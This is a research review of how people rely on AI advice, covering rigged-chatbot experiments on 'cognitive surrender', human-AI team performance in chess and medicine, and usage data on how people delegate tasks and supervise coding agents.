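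Shaw and Nave distinguish cognitive offloading, in which a person goes on reasoning with an AI's reply, from cognitive surrender, in which she hardly starts to reason and may come to think of the AI's reasoning as her own. People can use the same reply in either way, so experimenters have to infer from their behaviour which one took place.

### Puzzles with a rigged chatbot

Shaw and Nave ran three experiments with 1,372 participants, who each worked on seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat alone would cost $1.10. The correct answer is 5 cents.

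In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 had a chatbot beside each puzzle that they could consult or ignore. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, to give the correct answer to some randomly chosen puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others. It added a short explanation to each answer.

People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People who could consult the chatbot solved 71.0% when it had the correct answer and 31.5% when it had the wrong one. These figures include the nearly half of puzzles on which they didn't consult it. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. They also rated their confidence 11.7 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 100, than people working alone did. Those who happened to get more puzzles on which the chatbot was wrong were not significantly less confident.

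The second experiment gave some participants only 30 seconds per puzzle, which cut unaided accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. These participants consulted the chatbot slightly less often than people with unlimited time, although Shaw and Nave had expected them to rely on it more. Both groups followed its wrong answers at about the same rate (72% with the time limit, 75% without). Frequent users under time pressure still solved 71% of the puzzles when the chatbot was right, but only 12% when it was wrong.

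In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. They still followed more than half of the chatbot's wrong answers, but they rejected 42% of them, compared with 20% among participants without rewards or feedback. They also followed slightly more of the chatbot's correct answers, so they were more discerning rather than more suspicious in general. Because they received the money and the feedback together, it is unclear which of the two helped.

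Across the three experiments, people who trusted AI more were more likely to accept its wrong answers. People who enjoy effortful thinking, or who did well on a short intelligence test, were less likely to. In the second experiment, about a third of participants used the chatbot once or never, and their accuracy hardly depended on whether it was right. They trusted AI less than the frequent users did and enjoyed effortful thinking a little more, but did no better on the intelligence test. Their distrust protected them from the chatbot's mistakes, but it would also have kept them from benefiting from a more accurate chatbot.

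### How accurate the machine has to be

The first experiment can be used to estimate when access to a chatbot helps on average. If the chatbot is right with probability *p*, and people go on behaving as they did in the experiment, they will solve

71.0*p* + 31.5(1 − *p*)

per cent of the puzzles. This exceeds the 45.8% they solve alone when *p* is above 14.3/39.5, or about 36%. Sampling error alone makes that threshold uncertain by about ten points either way. Shaw and Nave's chatbot was wrong about half the time, yet people who had it solved roughly 51% of the puzzles overall, more than people who worked alone.

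The third experiment allows the same calculation with and without rewards and feedback.

| Condition | Working alone | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong | Accuracy at which access starts to help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 36% |
| Third, no rewards or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 31% |
| Third, rewards and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 53% |

Rewards and feedback made people better both at rejecting wrong answers and at solving puzzles alone. As a result, a faulty chatbot lowered these participants' accuracy by about 19 points, compared with 12 points for the others, and the chatbot had to be right more often to be worth using. The last two thresholds are less precise than the first, because each participant in that experiment solved only one puzzle without the chatbot.

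The assumption that behaviour stays the same is doubtful when a chatbot is very inaccurate or very accurate. People who discover that a chatbot is usually wrong will probably stop asking it, and people who are used to one that is nearly always right may stop checking. If their behaviour did stay the same, people using a chatbot that was right 95% of the time would get 69% of the puzzles right. They would get 95% right by following it on every puzzle, so their main mistake would be using it too little.

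### Giving up "I don't know"

A person who is unsure can also decline to answer, which Shaw and Nave did not measure. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments on this with 3,132 participants. They asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose details that people seldom write about online, and their language model, Step 3.5 Flash, got nearly all the questions wrong. Participants could always leave a question blank or write that they didn't know.

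| Experiment | Declined to answer, without AI | Declined to answer, with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1a: live AI, on request | 36% | 6% |
| 1b: recorded AI answers, on request | 44% | 3% |
| 2: on request, no money at stake | 17% | 1% |
| 2: on request, money at stake | 21% | 2% |
| 3: on request, no money at stake | 32% | 2% |
| 3: on request, money at stake | 41% | 8% |
| 4: shown automatically, no money at stake | 35% | 1% |
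| 4: shown automatically, money at stake | 39% | 7% |

In the last three experiments, participants with no money at stake were right 27.5% of the time without AI and 9.2% with it. Many must therefore have given up answers they would otherwise have got right. The second experiment asked about confidence, which rose from an average of 30 out of 100 without AI to 76 with it.

When money was at stake, participants gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining, so answering was worthwhile only if they were more than 50% likely to be right. In the third experiment, these stakes led participants to ask for the AI's advice on 4.5 questions out of six, down from 5.3, and they got slightly more right. But they still answered 92% of the questions and were right on only 16%, which works out to a loss of about 36 cents each over the six questions, compared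 with about 3 cents for people without AI. The stakes were small, and Marcoccia and colleagues note that larger ones might restore more refusals.

In the fourth experiment, the machine's answers appeared whether or not participants wanted them, so it comes closest to a case where judgement passes to a machine without anyone deciding to delegate it. Refusals fell as far as they did when people had to ask for the answers.

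Marcoccia and colleagues argue that sensible delegation can't explain the fall in refusals, since the advice was nearly always wrong. But someone who has found chatbots reliable on films, and doesn't know that the researchers chose questions the AI would get wrong, has a reason to stop declining when it gives her an answer. Her mistake is to assume that an AI that can name a film's director will also be right about the colour of a cartoon turtle. With newer models her trust would often have been justified, since GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash all failed on the hardest question but were frequently right on the others when the researchers tried them. If the AI were usually right, most of the fall in refusals would be an improvement, but nobody has yet tested whether refusals would fall as far.

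### Machines that decline to answer

If people stop saying "I don't know" because the machine always gives an answer, one remedy is a machine that sometimes withholds advice, which researchers call AI abstention. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, tested how abstention affects people's response to the advice they do get. Their 455 participants each made eight financial decisions, such as which credit card to take. For each decision, they chose an option, saw any advice from the AI and could then change their choice. One group got advice every time. The other group learned in advance that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to help, and saw "No advice available" on two of the middle four decisions.

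Everyone received advice on the last two decisions. Among participants who rated their own financial skill highly, 53.3% of those who had experienced abstention switched to the AI's choice, compared with 38.2% of those who had not. Among the other participants, the shares were 68.1% and 73.4%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Wolczynski and colleagues think that self-rated experts find it tiring to keep comparing the AI's advice with their own views, and that they get a break when the AI occasionally gives no advice.

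Another explanation is possible. When one group got no advice, the AI recommended that the other switch to a different good option, even if they had already chosen well. Experts may have become less receptive because the AI kept recommending changes to sound decisions. If so, giving no advice helped only because it replaced annoying advice.

Accepting more advice also does not mean judging it better. Each decision had two equally good options, so participants gained nothing by switching to the AI's choice. The researchers told participants that the AI abstained for a reason, but they chose at random when it would abstain. If a real system withheld its least reliable answers, its remaining advice would deserve more trust. In this experiment, the self-rated experts trusted the remaining advice more even though random abstention had not made it more reliable.

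### Whether "surrender" is the right word

Shaw and Nave looked at the cases in which a participant consulted the chatbot and it was wrong. They counted it as surrender when the participant followed the chatbot's answer (73.2% of these cases) and as offloading when the participant overruled it and answered correctly (19.7%). In the remaining 7.1%, the participant overruled it and was still wrong. The experiments recorded answers rather than thoughts, so they do not show whether people stopped thinking, as the word "surrender" suggests.

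A participant who wrongly worked out for herself that the ball cost 10 cents, and then saw the chatbot agree, would count as having surrendered. Many participants probably did something similar. In the first experiment, people followed the chatbot's wrong answer about 42% of the time when it gave one, but they were only 14 points less accurate than people working alone. So only about a third of the wrong answers they followed replaced a correct one, and most of the others would have been mistakes anyway. The classification also can't distinguish a person who checks a correct answer from one who accepts it blindly, since both end up right.

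Following a machine without checking can be reasonable. Shaw and Nave, who call this surrender, say it is "not inherently irrational" and may be the best policy when a system is statistically superior. A doctor who is right 70% of the time does best to follow a machine that is right 85% of the time, unless she has special evidence about the case. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) sets a stricter standard, on which people rely on AI appropriately only if they can tell correct advice from incorrect and act on the difference. By this standard, someone who always follows an accurate system is merely complying. The standard describes skilled use well, but it is too strict as a test of reasonableness, because people often cannot tell the difference, and following an accurate system may then be the best they can do. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment by Mishra, Holstein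 and colleagues, 240 people judged used-car prices with an AI that was right 75% of the time. Showing some of them how the AI had assessed the photographs and the specifications separately made them follow it more, but did not make them better at telling its correct advice from its mistakes.

Whether it is reasonable to follow a machine's answer depends on how reliable the person has grounds to think the machine is, how serious a mistake would be and how easily she could check. By this test, "surrender" fits the puzzles better than the film questions. Anyone can check the price of the ball by adding two numbers, and nearly half of the unaided answers were correct, so many people who followed the chatbot could have caught its mistake within seconds. A participant who has forgotten the film can check the answer only against another source, so her error is better described as misplaced trust.

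Even on the puzzles, unpaid participants had little reason to make the effort, and those who received money and feedback tried harder. But participants could not learn much about the chatbot from feedback on so few answers. Someone who consulted it on three of the six puzzles where it was available would have seen only three results, which would be weak grounds for changing her mind if she had used chatbots successfully for years.

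### Rigged advice and real advice

When researchers make a machine's advice wrong at random, they can show that the wrong advice causes mistakes, including among professionals. NEJM Clinician summarises a trial in which 44 physicians, all with 20 hours of training in AI, diagnosed fictitious patients and could consult ChatGPT. About 70% did so, and those whose version contained planted errors scored significantly lower. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI system. The most experienced readers rated 82% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%.

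These experiments can't show how often AI misleads people in practice, because the researchers decided how often it would be wrong. The first ten suggestions shown to the radiologists were all correct, to make the system look credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. A hospital that kept track of results would soon notice such a high error rate. A tool that is wrong once in a thousand cases would mislead far fewer people, even if they always followed it, though they would have less reason to be on guard.

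Evidence from real advice is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in working clinics, in which researchers checked whether physicians were copying the chatbot's assessments. A classifier could barely distinguish the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from those of physicians who didn't, and diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly between the two groups. This counts against wholesale copying, although the notes would also look alike if the chatbot mostly reached the same conclusions as physicians would have on their own.

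Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied real AI errors in a quiz tournament with 23 experienced players. On some questions, teams agreed on an answer, then saw answers from two AI systems and could change their own. They missed chances to adopt a correct AI answer 3.9% of the time, and dropped a correct answer for a wrong one from the AI 1.7% of the time. Unlike Shaw and Nave's participants, the players had to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's, could discuss it with teammates and had watched the systems make mistakes. They were also experts who enjoy quizzes, so the low rates may be weak evidence of how a tired person would treat a chatbot's answer about a contract.

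The players did much worse when an AI system agreed with them. If one of the two systems repeated a team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt the correct alternative 64.5% of the time. Mishra and colleagues found a similar effect when people assessed used cars with an AI's help. People who saw two separate assessments from the AI followed it more when the assessments agreed, although the AI was no more likely to be right in those cases. They did not become more cautious when the assessments disagreed.

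Warnings can help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians with AI training assessed six cases alongside ChatGPT's recommendations, three of which contained planted errors. Physicians who also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation scored 7.6 points higher than those who did not. However, the ratings came from three other language models, so some physicians may have improved by deferring to those models rather than by examining ChatGPT's reasoning.

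### From puzzles to judgement

The puzzles require reasoning, a higher-order ability, but only for a few seconds. The film questions test memory, and the only judgement involved is whether one knows enough to answer. That judgement is still important. For example, a patient who would have told her surgeon that she wasn't ready to decide may feel ready once a chatbot has given her a fluent recommendation.

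Both kinds of question have correct answers, so researchers can tell when someone has accepted a wrong one. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* points out that personal and moral advice may have no single correct answer. Researchers could not make a chatbot give a wrong answer about how highly the woman with the spinal condition should rate her present life, so they could not count wrong answers to find out whether she had surrendered that judgement. They would have to examine her thinking instead, for example by asking for her rating and her reasons before she sees the chatbot's, then checking whether she can explain any change.

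In the nearest existing evidence, advice from a chatbot that had just given people useless advice shifted their moral choices as much as advice from a good chatbot did. This makes it hard to assume people are more careful when values are involved, and they may well be less careful because they get no correction. Participants in the third puzzle experiment rejected twice as many wrong answers when they were paid and told at once whether they were right. The woman, by contrast, will see how her operation turns out but not how she would have fared without it.

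## Trials of humans and machines working together

Experiments with rigged chatbots show that people accept wrong answers, but they don't test whether a person and a machine do better together than either does alone. To test that, researchers need a machine that makes its own mistakes, and they need to score the person alone, the machine alone and the pair. The pair shows team complementarity if its score is the highest.

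### The average result before generative AI

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, most of which used older kinds of AI than today's chatbots. Their search found 5,126 papers, and they kept the 74 that reported scores for people alone, AI alone and the two together in enough detail. Those papers supplied 370 comparisons from 106 experiments. Because the experiments measured different things, Vaccaro and colleagues divided each difference between two averages by the standard deviation, the typical spread of individual scores.

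By this measure, pairs beat people working alone by 0.64 standard deviations. But they fell 0.23 short of whichever partner did better alone.

| Experiments | Pair compared with the better partner alone |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Deciding between fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating open-ended content | +0.19 (not statistically significant) |
| Human better alone | +0.46 |
| Machine better alone | −0.54 |

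This comparison is slightly unfair to pairs. Researchers use the same results to decide which partner is better, so when the two are about equally good, the pair is compared with whichever partner was luckier. The effect is small when one partner is clearly stronger.

The gain in creative tasks could be due to chance, since it rests on only 34 comparisons, but the difference between creative and decision tasks was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work is easier to divide, because the person can supply the idea and the machine can fill in the routine detail. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the machine each did the whole job, and the person then chose the final answer. People made the final decision in over 95% of the systems studied, so the results offer little evidence about other ways of working together.

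In an experiment that used the same design for several tasks, a machine that was right 73% of the time helped people spot fake hotel reviews and classify pictures of birds. People alone judged 55% of the reviews correctly. With the machine they reached 69%, still worse than the machine alone. On the birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and reached 90% with the machine, better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. The figures fit this explanation. If the errors were independent, at least one partner would have been right on about 88% of the reviews and 95% of the birds, so the pairs could have beaten the machine on both tasks.

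### Results with generative AI

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since repeated their earlier review for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to find and select the studies and extract the figures. By October 2026 the agents had collected 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. Human-AI pairs again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, and again did worse than the better partner alone, by 0.35.

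The second figure is much less reliable than the first. It comes from only 171 comparisons in 54 experiments, because most researchers never tested the machine alone. It also shrinks to 0.20 without the outlying experiments. The agents may have made mistakes too, since the review team checked their work on only 30 papers at each stage. The review covers only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, so many of the models in it are probably well behind those of late 2026. Newer models tend to be stronger, and pairs did worst in 2024 when the machine was stronger, so more recent studies may well find a larger shortfall.

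### Chess

Computers' lead over humans in chess has been growing for almost 30 years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. The next year, in León, Spain, Kasparov and Veselin Topalov played the first match of what Kasparov called Advanced Chess, in which each player could consult a computer during play. They drew 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier. In a 2010 essay in the New York Review of Books, Kasparov wrote that the machines had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics.

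In 2005 an online "freestyle" chess tournament allowed people and computers to enter in any combination. Teams of a person and a machine beat even the strongest computers playing alone. Two American amateurs using three ordinary computers won the tournament, defeating grandmasters who also used computers. Kasparov thought the amateurs' method of working with their computers made up for their weaker chess.

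Computers alone had surpassed even the best human-computer teams at chess by 2017, according to an essay in the medical journal JAMA described in Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026). Today a player who overrules a top engine during a game will nearly always make her position worse. People contribute more in correspondence chess, where games last for months and the international federation allows engines. Players choose which engines to use and which lines to analyse for days. But most games at the top level are draws, so it is hard to show that these choices still add much.

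Chess therefore supports both Kasparov's point that a good method can matter more than individual skill and Licklider's expectation that the partnership would be temporary. But chess suits machines unusually well, because everything relevant is on the board and the rules define winning. In medicine, a doctor may notice something about a patient that nobody has recorded.

### Breast screening in Sweden

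Between April 2021 and December 2022, in the largest trial of joint work, Swedish researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary breast screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to screening with AI support. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) reports that the AI sent low-risk scans to one radiologist and high-risk scans to two, and marked suspicious areas for them to examine. This cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%, which implies that nearly nine scans in ten had only one reader.

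Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the final results:

| | With AI support | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers detected at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

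The final analysis was mainly meant to check that AI support did not increase the number of cancers that appear between screenings, which are often aggressive. AI support passed this test. The rate of these cancers was 12% lower with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise.

Screening with AI found 76 more cancers (338 against 262), but only 11 fewer appeared between screenings (82 against 93), according to raw counts reported by ecancer. Some of the extra cancers might have surfaced after the two-year follow-up, and finding those early could save lives. Others might never have caused harm. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the trial measured neither deaths from breast cancer nor unnecessary diagnoses.

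In the trial, one or two radiologists using AI did at least as well as two without it, with little more than half the reading. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that many Swedish regions have begun to use the method. The trial is strong evidence that AI can help radiologists. But no group had its scans read by the AI alone, so the trial can't show team complementarity and provides no evidence about whether the radiologists could be removed.

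### Doctors with language models

Trials of doctors using language models more often test the machine alone as well, and the doctors compare less favourably with it. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six difficult cases based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual resources. For each case, the physicians had to propose diagnoses, give the evidence for and against them, and recommend next steps. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The typical score for physicians was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

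The model had some advantages. The researchers had refined its instructions in advance, while the physicians received no training in how to use it. Clinicians had also written up the cases, so the model didn't have to question patients or decide which details to record. But the physicians worked from the same summaries, and those with GPT-4 could have used it to raise their scores considerably.

Newer models have helped doctors more. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025, since expanded) tested 101 American generalists on real requests for specialist advice. Each doctor wrote plans for six patients: two with conventional resources, two with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and two with any tools they liked. Specialists had already rated thousands of possible actions by how much good or harm they would do. Doctors made better plans with access to AI, but they still scored below many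 AI systems working alone.

The doctors lost many of these points by leaving out good recommendations that GPT-5.4 had made. Wu and colleagues calculate that if the doctors had included them, the resulting plans would have been better than both the doctors' actual plans and the AI's. But this calculation relies on hindsight, because a doctor reading the model's advice doesn't know which recommendations the specialists will approve. Copying everything would also have been unsafe, since the AI systems tested gave advice with the potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. Over 80% of these severe errors were omissions, which a doctor can't catch by checking only what the machine has written.

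Reviews of the wider medical literature also find that adding a doctor to the machine brings no reliable gain. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found only ten suitable peer-reviewed studies of clinicians working with language models. In those that also tested the model alone, the pair did not always do better. The contrast with breast screening arises partly because the Swedish trial tested whether the pair could beat people, which is easier than beating the machine alone.

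### Why pairs fall short

In a dermatology trial reported in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians to answer questions alone, then showed them an AI's answer with its sources and let them revise their own. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The published figures imply the following breakdown of their 736 decisions, including how often they corrected the AI's mistakes and how often they rejected its correct answers.

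| Before revision | Decisions | Physician right after revision |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 473 | 467 |
| Only the AI right | 171 | 110 |
| Only the physician right | 48 | 31 |
| Both wrong | 44 | 0 |
| Total | 736 | 608 |

The AI was right in 644 cases, or 87.5%, so the physicians would have done better by adopting all its answers. They corrected 31 of its mistakes but ended up wrong in 67 cases where it had been right. In most of those 67, they had kept their own wrong answer rather than abandoned a correct one. To beat the AI, they needed to settle more than 78% of the disagreements correctly, but they got only 64% right. Real doctors thus had the same problem as in the earlier 100-case example.

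Physicians were more likely to accept the AI's answer when they thought a source supported it, whether or not the answer was right. When they thought at least one source supported the answer, they adopted 77% of the AI's correct answers, compared with 34% when they saw no support. But they also resisted only 35% of its wrong answers when they saw support, compared with 92% when they did not. The figures for wrong answers rest on 48 decisions. Chanda and colleagues also did not vary the sources at random, so some physicians may have judged a source to be supportive because the answer had already convinced them. Checking the sources was still worthwhile, since the AI was right far more often when they supported its answer, but the physicians were mistaken to treat that support as proof.

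A stronger machine may make people worse at catching its mistakes. In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) analysed seven clinical case studies and described a "dominance trap", in which people are discouraged from correcting a machine that performs much better than they do. If they are right, the 100-case example was too optimistic in assuming that the person would keep catching the same share of the machine's errors as it improved. They also found that a person and a machine can do better together than either would alone, even when the person relies too much on the machine, provided that the two tend to make different mistakes.

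### Better ways to combine them

If doctors are swayed by a machine's answer, one remedy is to have them commit to their own first. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 70 physicians and a version of GPT-4 that compared its analysis with the physician's and commented on both. Some physicians answered before seeing the AI's answer, and others saw the AI's first. The trial used the same cases and scoring as Goh and colleagues.

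Physicians scored 75% with conventional resources, 82% when they answered before the AI and 85% when they answered after it. The AI alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly different from either group that used it. The special design seems to have worked better than giving physicians an ordinary chatbot, although the two trials involved different physicians, who may have differed in their experience with AI. Part of the seven-point gain among those who answered first may also have come from looking at the case twice.

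Making physicians judge first did not make them more accurate than showing them the AI's answer first. On the final diagnosis and next steps, physicians who saw the AI's answer first did better by about nine points. One reason may be that the AI was copying the physicians. Everett and colleagues had instructed it to analyse each case independently, but the physicians pasted in their answers along with the case. In a sample of cases, the AI listed all three of a physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician had gone first, and 3% of the time when the AI had gone first. An obvious improvement would be to give the AI the case without the physician's answers. Judging first may also help physicians keep their skills, but a one-hour trial can't measure that.

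Another approach is to give the person and the machine different cases or parts of a task, as the Swedish trial did. The 2024 review found only three experiments that had assigned subtasks in advance. Their average result was positive but could easily have been due to chance. In the 2026 update, Vaccaro and colleagues found that pairs who divided the work did better, relative to the stronger partner working alone, than pairs who did not. This is a correlation, and researchers may have divided the work mainly in tasks that suited it. But it fits the image-classification experiments by Fügener and colleagues, in which people and an AI did well together when the AI chose which images to hand over to the people.

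Routing improves results partly by taking a decision away from the person. In Sweden the AI determined which scans got a second reader, though a radiologist still read every scan. If a system sent radiologists only the scans it flagged as suspicious, they could not correct its mistakes on the rest.

A third method is to collect separate answers and combine them by a rule, so that nobody has to decide when to overrule the machine. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases. Groups that mixed people and AI models were more accurate than groups of only people or only models, because people and models made different mistakes that tended to cancel out. This is better evidence for team complementarity than most trials provide, and it shows that people's answers can contain information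 the machine lacks, even if people are poor at combining their own answers with the machine's. Pooling is harder when the answer is a treatment plan instead of a single diagnosis, and it gives no individual the final say.

Machines might eventually take over this role too. Wu and colleagues found that general-purpose models gave safer advice when several AI systems worked as a team. If adding a second model that makes different mistakes costs less than adding a doctor, two models together may outperform a doctor working with one model.

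The JAMA essay described in Medical Economics concludes that once AI is consistently better than physicians at a task, having them check its work will probably make the results worse. Two of its four authors have a financial interest in the question, since one runs a health-AI company and another has invested in that company and in OpenAI. The essay's argument has some force against the usual arrangement, in which a doctor sees the machine's answer and decides whether to accept it, but less against pooling and routing, which few of the experiments supporting it tested.

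An average score also gives a trivial error the same weight as a fatal one. Suppose a machine makes 30 minor errors and 2 fatal ones in 1,000 cases, and a doctor who checks its work adds 10 minor errors but prevents one of the fatal ones. Accuracy falls from 96.8% to 95.9%, yet most patients would want the doctor to check. A trial would need many thousands of cases to detect such a rare benefit, and the trials of doctors working with language models have had a few hundred.

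## Records of how people use AI systems

In a trial, researchers choose the task and decide how people and the machine share it. OpenAI and Anthropic have published analyses of their usage records, which show what people hand over when nobody has set them a task. People mostly ask for information, text or code. In a small share of conversations they hand over personal judgements, and they tend to rate those conversations well.

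### Asking and doing

ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users by July 2025. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) had language models classify about 1.1 million messages, so that no person read them. They counted a message as "asking" if the user wanted information or advice, "doing" if she wanted ChatGPT to produce something, and "expressing" if she wanted neither.

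| | Example | All messages | Messages about work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking | What to look for in a health plan | 49% | 35% |
| Doing | Making an email more formal | 40% | 56% |
| Expressing | Sharing a feeling | 11% | 9% |

Asking and doing were equally common in July 2024. Asking then grew faster and reached 52% by mid-2025, according to eDiscovery Today's *Briefing Document Overview How People Use ChatGPT* (2025). Chatterji and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT creates economic value by supporting people's decisions.

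This does not necessarily mean that people mostly keep their judgement and use ChatGPT as an adviser, because the categories describe what a user wants to receive, not how much judgement she gives up. Asking includes questions about who succeeded Lincoln as president and how to choose a health plan. If the woman with the spinal condition asks whether to have the operation, her message counts as asking even if she does whatever ChatGPT recommends. A request to make an email more formal counts as doing, though the user has already decided what to say. In about two thirds of writing requests, users likewise wanted ChatGPT to edit, translate or otherwise rework text they had supplied.

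Messages about relationships or personal reflection made up 1.9% of the total, or about 50 million a day at the June 2025 rate of 2.6 billion.

### Whole tasks and shared ones

Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on the use of its Claude models, classes a conversation as "automation" when the user gives Claude a task and then adds little or no further input, or only asks for adjustments to the result. It classes a conversation as "augmentation" when the user and Claude collaborate on the task.

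In the first edition, Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) classed 57% of conversations as augmentation and 43% as automation. In September 2025 Anthropic put automation on its chat site at about 50%. Augmentation then rose from 52% in November 2025 to 53% in February 2026, according to PPC Land's *Experienced Claude users succeed 10% more and the gap is widening*. The share of chats in which users delegated whole tasks therefore rose a little and then partly fell back.

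Businesses that connected their own software to Claude delegated more, and automation made up 77% of their use in the September 2025 edition. PPC Land reports that this share had fallen sharply by February 2026, but attributes the fall to a change in how Anthropic classified workflows.

The split between automation and augmentation is a poor measure of delegated judgement. Translating a document counts as automation, although the original text largely determines the result. A long discussion about whether to leave a husband could count as augmentation even if the user adopts Claude's view. Anthropic now also rates how much Claude decides for itself, on a scale from 1 to 5. Translation and arithmetic score low, while building apps, websites and games scores high because it involves many choices.

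Anthropic (2026) used this scale in the June edition to compare its products. Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software, averaged 0.37 points more autonomy than Claude in the company's chat and Cowork products. About two thirds of the difference was because people delegated more on the same kinds of task. For blog posts and articles, the median chat or Cowork conversation had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session had one human prompt. A gap of 0.26 points remained when Anthropic compared only sessions that used its Sonnet models, so better models don't fully explain the difference. A product built for delegation may encourage people to delegate, or it may attract people who already want to.

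Scientists' use of Claude suggests which parts of a job people hand over. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* describes Anthropic's November 2026 analysis of 207,049 sessions. Data analysis made up 33.7% of the Claude sessions and 48.1% of the Claude Code sessions, although Anthropic estimates that researchers spend only 27.6% of their time on it. In an accompanying survey, scientists rated coming up with ideas and gathering data as more important to their results than analysis. They may prefer to come up with ideas themselves, or they may find Claude more useful for analysis. Analysis also includes weighing evidence, so it is not all routine.

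### From approving to interrupting

The main evidence on how people supervise agents comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published in February 2026. At the time, Claude Code asked its user to approve each action unless she changed the settings. According to jc-aiwiki, an online summary of the study, new users let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with at least 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Interruptions also became more common, rising from 5% of turns among people with about ten sessions to around 9% among experienced users. (A turn is the stretch of work between a user's message and the point where Claude stops.)

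These two trends are compatible, because a user who approves every action can prevent a mistake by refusing, while one who has switched approval off has to watch the agent and step in. Experienced users seem to have moved from approving each action to monitoring the agent and intervening, which resembles the "bounded autonomy" that Wheeler and colleagues' survey respondents favoured.

Growing trust may not fully explain the change. Some people may have wanted more automatic approval from the start but taken a while to find the setting. Those who disliked the agent probably gave up long before their 750th session, leaving mostly people it suited in the experienced group. Users also relied on the agent to recognise when it needed help. AI Agent Economy's *Claude Code Auto Mode* reports that Claude stopped to ask for clarification twice as often as people interrupted it.

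The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. Because this growth was steady rather than jumping with each new model, Anthropic infers that models could handle more autonomy than people give them. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* explains that Anthropic calls this a "deployment overhang" and cites an estimate by the evaluator METR that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours. But that estimate is for a 50% success rate, and a user who loses a day's work when the agent fails has good reason to give it less freedom. An agent may also finish five hours of human work in much less time, so METR's estimate is not directly comparable to the length of a turn.

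Anthropic has since changed the default on most plans so that a classifier screens the agent's actions in place of routine approval by the user. Its announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, reports that 25% of interactive sessions were starting with permission checks switched off, and argues that the new mode is safer than the way people typically respond to permission prompts. That is plausible if many users were approving actions without reading them. The change also means that future approval rates will partly reflect Anthropic's choice of default rather than users' wishes.

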